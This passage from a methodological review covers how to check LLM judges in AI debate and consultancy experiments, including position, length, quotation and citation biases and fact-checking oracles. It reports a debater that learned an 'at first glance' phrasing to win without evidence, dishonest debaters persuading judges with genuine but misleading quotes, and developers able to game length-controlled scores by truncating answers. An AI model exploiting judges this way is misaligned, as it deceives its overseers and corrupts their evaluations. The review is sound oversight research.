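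The smaller values are hard to interpret because MT-Bench allows ties. If ties count in the total, a judge that calls a tie on 10% of pairs and splits the rest evenly will choose A 45% of the time, so it will appear biased by 0.05, its distance from an even split. In a forced choice, the flip rate must be at least twice this distance. Llama 3.3 70B has a distance of 0.057 and a flip rate of only 0.077, so either ties or differences between the runs must have affected these values. An evaluation with two options should force a choice, or at least report ties separately.

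Task difficulty seems to affect flip rates as much as the choice of model does. Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 16 judges and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25% and GPT-4o-mini's from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench.

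Position bias can be even worse on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders on 46% of pairs in one dataset and 56% in another. Random choice would produce this result on 50% of pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, the most consistent of eight judges failed the swap test on 24% of verdicts, and the average failure rate was 31%.

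Recent frontier models also show position bias. *mimeo* (2026), a test of instructions compiled from experts' public writing, used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro among its judges. When the answers were swapped, Claude kept its verdict on 54% to 88% of pairs and GPT on 54% to 79%, depending on the experiment and the question. The judges could also call a tie, so a judge guessing evenly among A, B and tie would be consistent only a third of the time, compared with half the time if it were guessing between two answers.

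An evaluator also cannot assume that the bias favours the first answer, as it did in 2023. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent pairs of verdicts on a set of text summaries. It chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave far fewer order-dependent pairs (142) and favoured the second position much less strongly. Norman and colleagues had measured a distance of just 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench, so a judge that does well on one kind of material may do badly on another.

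Some evidence also suggests that order can be a minor problem. *AgentLens* (2026) compared coding agents running on Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, and found that five overall metrics kept the same direction after a swap when the agents differed greatly in quality. That fits the finding about close pairs. A debate with a carefully chosen wrong answer is meant to be close, and its transcript is long, so it is probably one of the harder cases. However, none of these newer model tests used debates over a hidden text, so evaluators still have to measure their own judge on their own transcripts.

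### What averaging over orders removes and what it leaves

Averaging over both orders lowers the judge's score from 81% to 76%, regardless of where the answer key placed the correct answer. But the judge's verdict still depends on the order for at least a fifth of the questions. The average gives half credit for each of these, the same as the expected score from a coin toss. That half credit doesn't help someone who needs a verdict on one particular answer. Averaging also doesn't shrink a gap between protocols like the one between 81.5% and 71%.

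If the judge states probabilities, the evaluator can average them across the two answer orders before choosing an answer. Suppose the judge gives the true answer 95% when it is in position A and 40% when it is in position B. The average is 67.5%, so the combined verdict is right even though one of the two verdicts was wrong. Averaging works if the judge is less confident when position misleads it. It fails in the cases Khan and colleagues found, where the judge is about 99% sure of opposite answers in the two orders. The average is then close to 50%, and tiny differences decide the verdict.

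Averaging over a swap removes only the biases that the swap reverses. If the evaluator exchanges the answer letters but always lets the defender of the true answer speak last, the average will still include any last-speaker advantage. Consultancy has only one speaker, so the swap can change the letters and the order of the options but not the speaking order. Balancing the order in both debate and consultancy may therefore remove more bias from one than from the other.

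### Why swapping lowered accuracy on LLMBar

One recent result seems to count against using position swapping at all. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested several bias remedies on five models. On LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, all five models agreed less often with the correct label after swapping. For three of them (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), the drop remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On MT-Bench, swapping helped slightly.

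| Judge | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swapped | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swapped | Ties on MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 66.0% | 66.7% | 3%, 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 58.0% | 58.8% | 24%, 33% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.0% | 66.5% | 4%, 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 4%, 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 63.5% | 68.2% | 4%, 13% |

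This happened because of how Soumik combined the two verdicts. Soumik kept the verdict if both agreed and recorded a tie if they disagreed, following the cautious rule from 2023. A combined verdict counted as correct only if it exactly matched the label, so a tie was wrong whenever the label was A or B. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every disagreement scored zero. On MT-Bench, 24% of the human labels were ties, and some of the new ties matched them.

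In the notation above, a single reading in a balanced order has an expected accuracy of *r* + (*m* + *n*)/2. The tie rule reduces this to *r*, a drop of half the flip rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall of 7.5 points would therefore correspond to flips on about 15% of questions, GPT-4o's 11.1 points to about 22% and Llama's 6.5 points to about 13%. These estimates are rough because they assume that the verdict in the original order was right on half of the flipped questions. On the same assumption, averaging the two verdicts instead of declaring a tie would have left the scores roughly unchanged.

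Soumik recommends avoiding position swaps on adversarial items. The results support the narrower conclusion that when every question has a right answer, disagreements between the two orders should not become ties that count as errors. An evaluator can average the accuracies from the two orders, or let the judge abstain and report separately how often it abstains and how accurate it is when it answers.

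The same study also shows that a position test can easily miss the problem. Soumik measured position bias by giving each judge two identical answers, and found a bias of at most 0.04 in any of the five models, which he calls negligible. But a judge can recognise identical answers and call a tie, which it can't sensibly do when the answers differ. Swapping real answers on MT-Bench raised GPT-4o's ties from 4% to 21%, which means its verdict often changed with the order. Soumik calls this "position sensitivity" to distinguish it from position bias, and it is the more relevant measurement for an oversight evaluation.

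Reducing the flips would be better than averaging over them, but the evidence that a better prompt can do this is weak. Soumik credits a prompt that combined scoring criteria with step-by-step reasoning for making verdicts more stable, because Claude Sonnet 4 ended with ties on 12% of MT-Bench pairs after swapping instead of 33%. Most of that improvement may have come from fewer ties before swapping. With step-by-step reasoning alone and no swapping, the model's ties had already fallen from 24% to 4%. Swapping therefore added roughly nine points under either kind of prompt, and for three of the other four judges the combined prompt ended with slightly more ties than plain swapping.

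## Checking for a preference for longer arguments

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour a longer argument whatever its quality. In an oversight evaluation, it can distort the result of a debate, because the longer argument may win due to its length. It can also distort a comparison between protocols if the judge reads more text in one than in the other. For example, if every argument has 150 words, the judge reads 300 words in a round of debate but only 150 in a round of consultancy.

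Like position bias, a judge's preference for longer arguments inflates accuracy in a debate only if it favours the correct side more often than the incorrect one. The debater on the correct side may well find more to write because the facts support its case, so the first step is to count the words in the correct and incorrect arguments separately.

### The 2024 tournament

Khan and colleagues encountered verbosity bias while testing critique-and-refinement, one of their methods for improving debaters. In this method, a second model criticises a draft argument and the debater rewrites it. The rewritten arguments won more often, but many were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the method had improved the arguments or only lengthened them.

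Khan and colleagues tested whether the judge preferred longer arguments by running a tournament of six debaters, with Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each writing arguments of 100, 200 and 300 words. The debates covered 291 QuALITY questions, and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Each debater received an Elo rating, a measure from chess in which a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%. The ratings rose with word count, and they concluded that the judge was biased towards length.

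Longer arguments persuaded this 2024 judge more often in the tournament. The extra words may have been useful, because a 300-word argument has room for more reasoning and more quotations than a 100-word one.

### Word limits and equal transcripts

Asking a model for a set number of words doesn't reliably control length. Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested, although GPT-4-Turbo was more precise. Khan and colleagues therefore asked debaters for 100 words and rejected any argument outside 70 to 150 words. They generated three candidates for every argument they needed. If too few had an acceptable length, they cut the overlong ones and marked where they had done so. A cut can remove evidence, and a judge may penalize the debater for a visible cut. An evaluator who copies this method should check that the cuts don't affect one side more than the other.

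The range still allows one argument to be twice as long as its rival, and debaters using critique-and-refinement tended to write more within that range. With the limits in place, the same models were still more persuasive with critique-and-refinement than without it. Length is therefore unlikely to explain all of the original improvement, but it may explain some.

To make debate and consultancy comparable, Khan and colleagues gave consultants twice the allowance.

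| Protocol | Words requested per argument | Words allowed per argument | Arguments in three rounds | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 100 | 70 to 150 | 6 | 900 |
| Consultancy | 200 | 140 to 300 | 3 | 900 |

Transcripts can differ in length even when both protocols have the same word limit. The arguments in either protocol can total from 420 to 900 words, and the judge's questions to a consultant add more, so the average transcript length is worth reporting along with the limit.

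If consultancy and debate have the same total word limit, a consultant also gets up to 900 words to defend one answer, while each debater gets 450. If the consultant were limited to 450 too, the judge would read twice as much in a debate. Double consultancy avoids this problem because, like debate, it presents a case for each answer, so its arguments can have the same word limits as the debaters'.

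Khan and colleagues also checked whether debate had beaten consultancy with human judges only because its transcripts were longer. Their first four trials with people had no word limits. In the fifth, they compared short arguments of 80 to 110 words with long ones of 300 to 350, using 32 questions and 578 judgements. In the sixth, they limited debaters to 150 words and consultants to 300, using 16 questions and 318 judgements. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

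The trial had only sixteen questions and also changed the debaters' prompt, so comparing it with the earlier trials can't show how much length had contributed to debate's lead. But its result counts against the idea that debate won only by giving people more to read. Debate's lead in the main human experiment, where consultants were allowed 300 words per argument, is further evidence against that idea.

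Giving a judge more text doesn't always help. When Khan and colleagues extended debates to as many as six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo largely kept its accuracy. Accuracy in consultancy rose with more rounds, possibly because the judge asked more questions. Transcripts of unequal length can therefore favour either protocol. A tight length limit may make judging harder for humans, because nine of the 16 human judges who answered a survey found longer debate arguments easier to judge.

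### Estimating the result at equal length

Word limits only work if the evaluator sets them before the agents write. There are three ways to adjust for length in finished transcripts.

The simplest check is truncation, or cutting the longer argument to the length of the shorter one. This can remove the decisive passage, or a claim that the opponent answers in the next round. Another check is to use matched pairs, keeping only the debates in which the two sides wrote about the same amount. Matching leaves the arguments intact, but it shrinks the sample and may change its difficulty, since questions on which one side had little to write are the most likely to drop out.

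The third option is a regression that uses every transcript to estimate what would have happened at equal length. The standard version comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a test in which a model judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The chatbot's win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring its answer. In simplified notation, the regression is

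*P*(win) = logistic[θ + φ × tanh(Δ/*s*) + ψ × γ]

where logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The terms are:

- θ is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline model.
- Δ is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference.
- φ is the strength of the relationship between length and the judge's preference. The tanh function flattens out, so that extra words matter less once the difference is already large.
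- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

After fitting the regression, the evaluator sets Δ to zero, which removes the length term. The length-controlled win rate is the average over all instructions of

logistic[θ + ψ × γ]

For example, suppose ψ × γ is zero for an instruction, θ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8. If the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.81), or 69%. At equal length it is logistic(0.2), or 55%, so the extra length adds 14 percentage points.

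Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling chatbots to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows three of the six models they tried. GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its standard version scores 50% by definition.

| Chatbot | Raw win rate: concise, standard, verbose | Length-controlled: concise, standard, verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
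| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |

The correction worked very well for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1, the difference between the concise and verbose versions fell only from 15 points to 12. The correction may have been incomplete, or Claude's concise answers may have left out something useful.

An evaluator could adapt the method to debate by predicting whether the judge chooses the correct answer. Δ would then be the length of the correct side's arguments minus the length of the incorrect side's:

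*P*(correct verdict) = logistic[α + φ × tanh(Δ/*s*)]

The estimated accuracy at equal length is logistic(α). This estimate does not account for question difficulty, which the evaluator could add if several judges or protocols had been tested on the same questions.

The regression needs both long and short answers from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If one model always writes more than the other, the data can't separate the effect of its length from that of its ability. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Strict word limits cause a milder version of the problem, because they leave little variation in length from which to estimate φ.

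A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues describe how a developer could deliberately cut short a model's answers to instructions it handles badly. The model would then lose mostly when its answers are short, and an ordinary regression would attribute those losses to length and raise its score. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first. Changes in length can still affect the measure. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate rose from 23% to 29% when only the target length of its answers changed.

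The main evidence for the correction is that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking of chatbots closer to the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The votes may also have a length bias. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* describes a similar correction to Arena's own rankings, which gives the length difference a score as if it were another model. Agreement with these votes is some evidence that the correction captures human preference, but the judge in an oversight evaluation needs to pick the true answer.

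The method is still used. For example, *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates. For judges that score each answer separately, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* instead estimates the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts it from each answer's score. This improved the average performance of 33 reward models (models trained to score answers) by 3.11 on a standard test.

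### When length carries evidence

All these corrections can remove merit along with bias. A debater may write more because the story contains three passages that support its answer and only one that supports its opponent's. If the judge finds the three passages more convincing, that is good judgement. But the regression cannot separate the effect of the extra evidence from the effect of length, so φ includes part of the effect of the evidence, and setting Δ to zero removes that part.

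*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* supports this objection. It divides the win rate into "desirability", which covers length-independent qualities such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer, which depends on length. Its experiments indicate that length affects judges through information mass. Whether that is a bias depends on whether the information helps to settle the question. One of the paper's controlled prompts asked for trivial details and tangential anecdotes, and another asked for material that strengthened the central argument.

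An evaluator can separate the effects of length and evidence by changing one while controlling the other. In a padding test, the evaluator lengthens an argument without adding content, so a judge who cares only about content has no reason to prefer the longer version. In a truncation test, the evaluator shortens a complete argument by removing content, so the same judge should prefer the original.

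Zheng and colleagues ran an early padding test in 2023. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. All three judges had correctly called a tie when comparing identical answers, so that comparison alone would not have revealed the bias.

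GPT-4's good result is hard to reconcile with the tournament a year later, in which GPT-4-Turbo favoured debaters who made longer arguments. The longer arguments in the tournament may have contained better evidence. It is also possible that GPT-4 detected the repeated list despite the rewording and would have preferred answers with subtler padding. The two judges were different versions of the model, too.

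Soumik ran both tests on the five judges from his study of position swapping. For the padding test, a model expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length.

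| Judge | Padding bias, basic prompt | Padding bias, step-by-step reasoning | Padding bias, reasoning, criteria and swapping | Preferred the complete answer, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

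With the basic prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude leaned towards shorter answers. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every judge favours length. Applying a verbosity correction developed for another judge might even increase the bias.

The evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak, because −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. On 50 pairs without ties, the score of a judge with no preference would have a standard error of 0.14. Claude's preference also reversed under both of the more elaborate prompts, and GPT-4o moved from neutral to a clear preference for longer answers. Soumik recommends the combined prompt in the fourth column for making verdicts more stable, so a change that helps with one bias may make another worse.

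The way the pairs were built is another reason for caution. The longer answer was in position A in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge that always chose A would score +0.36 even if length had no effect on its choices. Position can't explain the scores in the fourth column, where the judge read each pair in both orders and a disagreement counted as a tie. Soumik's first analysis confused position with length. He corrected it, but the paper still states in one summary sentence that all five judges prefer concise answers. According to the paper's appendix, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original in 16 pairs, so the longer answer in those pairs wasn't the padded one. The tests date from 2025, and newer versions of these models may behave differently.

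The truncation results rule out a judge that ignores both length and content, or one that always prefers the shorter answer. They can't rule out verbosity bias, because the complete answer is also the longer one. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the complete answer every time, yet it also strongly preferred padded answers. Soumik concludes that the Gemini and Llama judges favour length regardless of quality, but neither test compares a long, poor answer with a short, good one, so the results don't show which the judges would choose.

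### Padding a finished debate

The evaluator of a debate knows which side is right, so they can test whether the judge prefers longer arguments. They can pad the correct side's arguments in a set of finished transcripts, then restore the originals and pad the incorrect side's instead. If the judge is 80% accurate with the correct side padded and 70% accurate with the incorrect side padded, the 10-point difference is the net effect of moving the extra words from one side to the other. A judge who weighs only content would be about equally accurate both times.

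Padding is easier to use in a debate than truncation, because it leaves every original claim in place and the opponent's replies still make sense. The padding should contain no new quotations, since the judge might respond to those instead of the length. Testing more than one kind of padding, such as repetition and irrelevant detail, also helps, because a judge may penalise obvious repetition and still favour arguments lengthened in other ways.

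For the truncation test, the evaluator can replace a passage that supports the correct answer with filler of the same length. If accuracy falls, the judge was using the evidence. If padding has little effect but replacing evidence has a large one, controlling for length would probably understate the judge's accuracy, and the raw figure is the better estimate. If padding changes many verdicts, it is safer to run new debates under tighter word limits, because the regression can't separate the effect of padding on φ from the effect of evidence.

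## Checking reliance on quotations and other signs of evidence

As the Tangier debate showed, a quotation tool checks a passage's wording but not who is speaking. It also doesn't check whether the passage supports the debater's claim, or what the next sentence adds. A judge who can't read the text has to work these out from the arguments, which is much harder than counting the verified quotes on each side.

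The instructions in these experiments may encourage judges to count quotations. Khan and colleagues told debaters to keep introducing new quotes and to point out when an opponent had none. Kenton and colleagues adapted that study's judge instructions, and all three of their rules about quotations concern whether a passage is genuine. A judge who follows these rules will discount a fabricated quotation but may still be impressed by a genuine one that doesn't support the debater's claim.

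### What the 2023 Anthropic update found

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes early experiments with this kind of verification at the AI company Anthropic. Copies of Claude 2 debated QuALITY questions, each writing one argument without seeing its opponent's. Training rewarded the debater for convincing the judge and taught the judge to predict the correct answer. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps.

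Radhakrishnan did not test whether the judge favoured the side that quoted more. Debaters could quote as much of the passage as they liked, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training. This is weak evidence against a strong preference for quoted text, since debaters could have won more often by quoting more if the judge had one. But a judge may still favour whichever side has more quotes, even if the average amount never changes.

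The debater did find another shortcut in early runs, before the judge was also being trained. Radhakrishnan explains in a reply to a comment that the debater learned to begin its case for a wrong answer by saying that the correct one might seem right "at first glance", and then to claim that a closer look supported its own answer. The judge favoured this appearance of careful reading, which required no evidence. Training the judge alongside the debater solved the problem.

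The update includes three full transcripts with the correct answers, but not the judge's verdicts. Counting the verified quotes gives a different result for each transcript.

| Question | Quotes for the true answer | Quotes for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| How Johnny and Mrs. Perkins get on | 3, including one repeat | 3 |
| Where Dan took Blote | 1 | 3 |
| How a president could hide an affair | 4 | 2 |

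In the second story, Dan takes a character called Blote to a prison, and the false answer is that he takes him to a time machine factory. The debater defending the factory quoted Blote saying he had reached "the assembly area" and admiring the machines' "bar-type construction". The quotation is genuine, but Blote is wrong about where he is. The other debater quoted a passage about a barred door and a place "where they do time", but made a copying error. The judge therefore saw the best evidence for the truth marked as unverified, because the tool marks miscopied quotations the same way as invented ones.

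### Quotations in the 2024 debates

Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters were more likely to repeat quotes or make them up. The researchers suggest that reliable quoting helps explain why GPT-4-Turbo was more persuasive. The number of quotes can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models quoted most often, though in shorter passages, and were generally less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo.

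Some of this pattern comes from how Khan and colleagues strengthened the debaters. In one method, the judge model also chose the most persuasive of several drafts after the tool had marked the quotes. If the chosen drafts contained more verified quotes, the judge model probably preferred such quotes. In the other method, critique-and-refinement, the critic had instructions to look for repeated and unverified quotes, so an increase in verified quotes there is weak evidence about the judge's preferences.

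Another comparison gave GPT-4-Turbo judges only arguments, only quotations, or both. Judges were least accurate with arguments alone, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. They were much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, which suggests that the accompanying prose mainly helped the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues kept both because that is more natural for human judges. The result shows that genuine quotations help, but not how judges use them, since a judge who merely counted quotations would also do well with quotations alone if the honest side usually had more.

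Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to trust them. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by editing finished transcripts, either removing the marks that showed whether quotes were verified or relabelling one side's verified quotes as unverified. Under their early prompts, the judge's accuracy barely changed. They then wrote a stricter prompt that explained the quote system more clearly and reminded the judge of it at the reasoning stage. With this prompt, accuracy was high when the false side's quotes were marked unverified and low when the true side's were.

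The stricter prompt fixed the original fault but made the verdict depend heavily on the marks. The relabelled quotes were still genuine. A judge that rejects a good argument when its marks change may also be too easily persuaded by a poor argument with many favourable marks.

Human judges relied on quotations too. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 13 (81%) said they relied mostly on quotes. They may have meant that they read the quotes closely, or that they were impressed by how many there were. When Khan and colleagues examined the debates that people had judged wrongly, they attributed 67% of the errors at least partly to the correct debater's poor choice of quotes. Often the debater had missed a passage in the story that would have settled the question. This suggests that the content of the quotes mattered to the judges, although the evidence is the researchers' reading of the transcripts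 and not an experiment.

### Comparing the judge with a rule that counts quotes

An evaluator can use existing debates to test whether a judge is counting verified quotes. The evaluator first scores a rule that always picks the side with more verified quotes, then calculates the judge's accuracy separately for debates where the true answer has more of them and debates where the false answer does.

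Suppose an evaluator has 400 debates with no ties in the count:

| Side with more verified quotes | Debates | Judge's accuracy | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 260 | 88% | 229 |
| False answer | 140 | 54% | 76 |
| All debates | 400 | 76% | 305 |

The counting rule gets 260 of 400 debates right, or 65%. The judge does more than count, because a judge that only counted would get every debate in the second row wrong. But the judge's accuracy falls by 34 points when the count favours the false answer. With 140 debates in the smaller group, the standard error of that difference is about 4.7 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

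If the count favoured each side equally often, the judge's accuracy would be (88% + 54%)/2, or 71%. More generally, if *s* is the share of debates in which the true answer has more quotes,

accuracy = 54% + 34% × *s*

With *s* at 40%, accuracy falls to about 68%. The formula also shows how two protocols can get different scores from the same judge. If a new debater prompt raised *s* from 65% to 80%, accuracy would rise from 76% to 81%, even if the judge became no better at weighing evidence.

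The number of quotes may not cause the 34-point difference. The correct answer may have fewer quotes because it is hard to support, and the judge would then do worse on those questions even if the number of quotes didn't affect its decisions. Khan and colleagues found that the correct answer was difficult to support with quotations in 26% of the debates that people judged wrongly. The side with more quotes may also have written more, so the evaluator should control for length.

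The result also depends on what counts as a quote. Michael and colleagues counted only quoted material that had not already appeared in the debate. Applying that rule to the Mrs. Perkins transcript turns a 3–3 tie into a 3–2 lead for the false answer. A debater can also raise its count by splitting one passage into three quotes, so it helps to repeat the analysis with the number of quoted words instead. Ties need a separate row in the table.

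With enough debates, a regression can estimate the effects of quotes and length together. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used this approach to study how citations affect preferences between answers to scientific questions. Their main dataset contained 12,249 pairs. For each pair, they measured the difference in citation count, citation diversity, length and unique content, while allowing for differences between models and types of question. Diversity was the entropy of the citations,

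−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of citations that go to source *i*. Four citations to one source score 0, and one citation to each of four sources scores 2.

People preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. When the difference in diversity between an answer and its rival increased by one standard deviation, the answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in the difference in citation count lowered it by 3.5 points. All four model judges also preferred diversity, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, and with one of them, Skywork, a higher count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points. More citations therefore don't always make an answer more persuasive. However, the human judges in this study could open the cited sources, while a debate judge usually sees only the passages that the debaters select.

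### Adding quotations that prove nothing

To separate the effect of the number of quotations from the difficulty of the question, the evaluator has to change the number of quotations, for example by adding two genuine but irrelevant passages from the story to the false side's arguments. In a control version, the false side instead gets unquoted filler with the same number of words. If the judge is 80% accurate with the filler and 72% accurate with the irrelevant quotations, the quotations lower accuracy by eight points beyond any effect of length. The evaluator should then repeat the test with the true side, since a judge may penalise whichever side uses irrelevant quotations.

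Limiting each side to the same number of quotes or quoted words would remove the difference but, like a correction for length, could also remove real evidence. Training the judge may work better. It worked against the "at first glance" formula, but Radhakrishnan reports this only in a comment and did not test training on quotations.

### When the count is good evidence

A judge who can't read the text may be right to consider how many passages support each answer. If lies are harder to support than the truth, an answer with more relevant quotations is more likely to be true. In the 400 debates, choosing the answer with more quotations is correct 65% of the time, so a judge with no other information should do that. Equalising the number of quotations would then remove a real advantage of debate, and 76% would be the fairer score for questions of the same kind.

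The advantage may not carry over to other questions. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY partly because its long stories contain many passages that make the best distractor look true. These passages keep the debates competitive, but they also give a dishonest debater plenty to quote. A larger body of text, such as the scientific literature, would give both sides even more material. Some true answers are also hard to support with quotations because they depend on an inference or on something that never happens.

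Training makes this worse if the judge rewards the number of quotes. Both debaters will learn to supply more quotes, relevant or not, and the count will become a poorer guide to the truth. The 65% measured with today's debaters is therefore not a safe estimate for debaters trained against the same judge. An evaluator who considers the count legitimate can still report the 76%, but should give the 65%, the 88% and the 54% alongside it.

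### Citations, expert labels and other authority cues

A debater with no hidden text to quote may cite a book, a paper or an expert instead. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) inserted fake citations into one of two answers and checked whether six model judges kept their verdicts. They also repeated the comparison with both answers unchanged to measure how often verdicts changed anyway.

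| Judge | Same verdict after a fake citation | Same verdict on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66% | 91% |
| Qwen2 | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 93% |
| GLM-4 | 80% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 | 87% | 92% |

GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict on 15% of pairs after a fake citation was added, but it did so almost as often when it judged the same pairs again without one. ChatGPT changed its verdict far more often with the citation than without it. Fake quotations and book references had more influence than web addresses did. These figures don't show how often the change favoured the answer with the citation, so an evaluator should also record the direction of each change.

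In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a GPT-4o-mini judge often called genuine references added to the end of answers "unnecessary" and lowered the score. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), all seven models made more factual errors when a claim came with a citation, whether real or fabricated. Attaching a fabricated citation to a true claim made the models 3 to 22 percentage points more likely to deny it. The prestige of the publication made no difference. A weak citation can therefore reduce support for an honest debater, and an evaluator can't assume that every authority cue makes an argument more appealing.

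Labels can influence a judge even when the answer contains no new evidence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), model judges preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by those from a human, a language model and an unknown source. They also favoured answers with a recent date, but rarely mentioned the date in their explanations. By contrast, Ye and colleagues describe a judge that openly favoured an answer because it had citations. A judge's explanations may reveal a bias but can't rule one out, so the evaluator still has to change the label or citation and see whether the verdict changes.

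### Fact-checking that made judges less accurate

An experiment from April 2026 found that a small amount of checking by a tool that checks claims, and not just wording, could make judges less accurate. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 to write descriptions of three invented worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the descriptions and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates.

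The judge, either Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, could not read the description but could ask an "oracle" whether it supported a claim. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model that could read the description and answer yes, no or "not addressed". The author varied how many questions the judge could ask and measured how often the dishonest debater won.

| Queries allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
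|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

For the 70B judge, one query raised the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 28. The 8B judge's increase from 59 to 68 could be due to chance, but two queries raised the number to 83. The perfect score with 20 queries comes from only 39 debates, and a judge with a true error rate of 5% would have about a one-in-seven chance of making no mistakes in that many.

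Judges got some debates right without queries but wrong with them, for two main reasons. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle answered that it was false. For example, the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the party had paid but did not mention a dispute, so the oracle should have replied "not addressed". It answered no, which undermined the honest debater's case.

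The other failure accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's cases and is closer to the problem with quotations. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as support for the debater's whole argument. Elasky and colleagues describe a related failure in which judges accept the framing of a proposed solution and check the solution only within that framing.

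The author is unsure whether these results show a real weakness in debate. A better oracle might prevent the first failure, and the second was already much less common with the larger judge. But the author notes that people also draw bad conclusions from accurate fact-checks, so greater ability may not remove the problem entirely. The 8B judge was also at a disadvantage because it ran out of room for text when it tried to ask many questions.

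The low error rate without queries also needs an explanation. The author did not report a naive-judge baseline. In the one sample question, the correct answer contains specific figures and the wrong answer has none. If that was common, the judge could have done well by choosing the more detailed answer, and the queries may have distracted it from that cue.

An evaluator who adds a fact-checker should therefore keep a condition without queries and save every question the judge asks. Comparing the fact-checker's replies with the text will reveal the first failure. The evaluator can find the second by marking whether each queried claim, if true, would favour one answer over the other. If most of the queries are about claims consistent with both answers, the judge is checking facts without testing the argument.

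## Checking answer options, labels and debaters who concede

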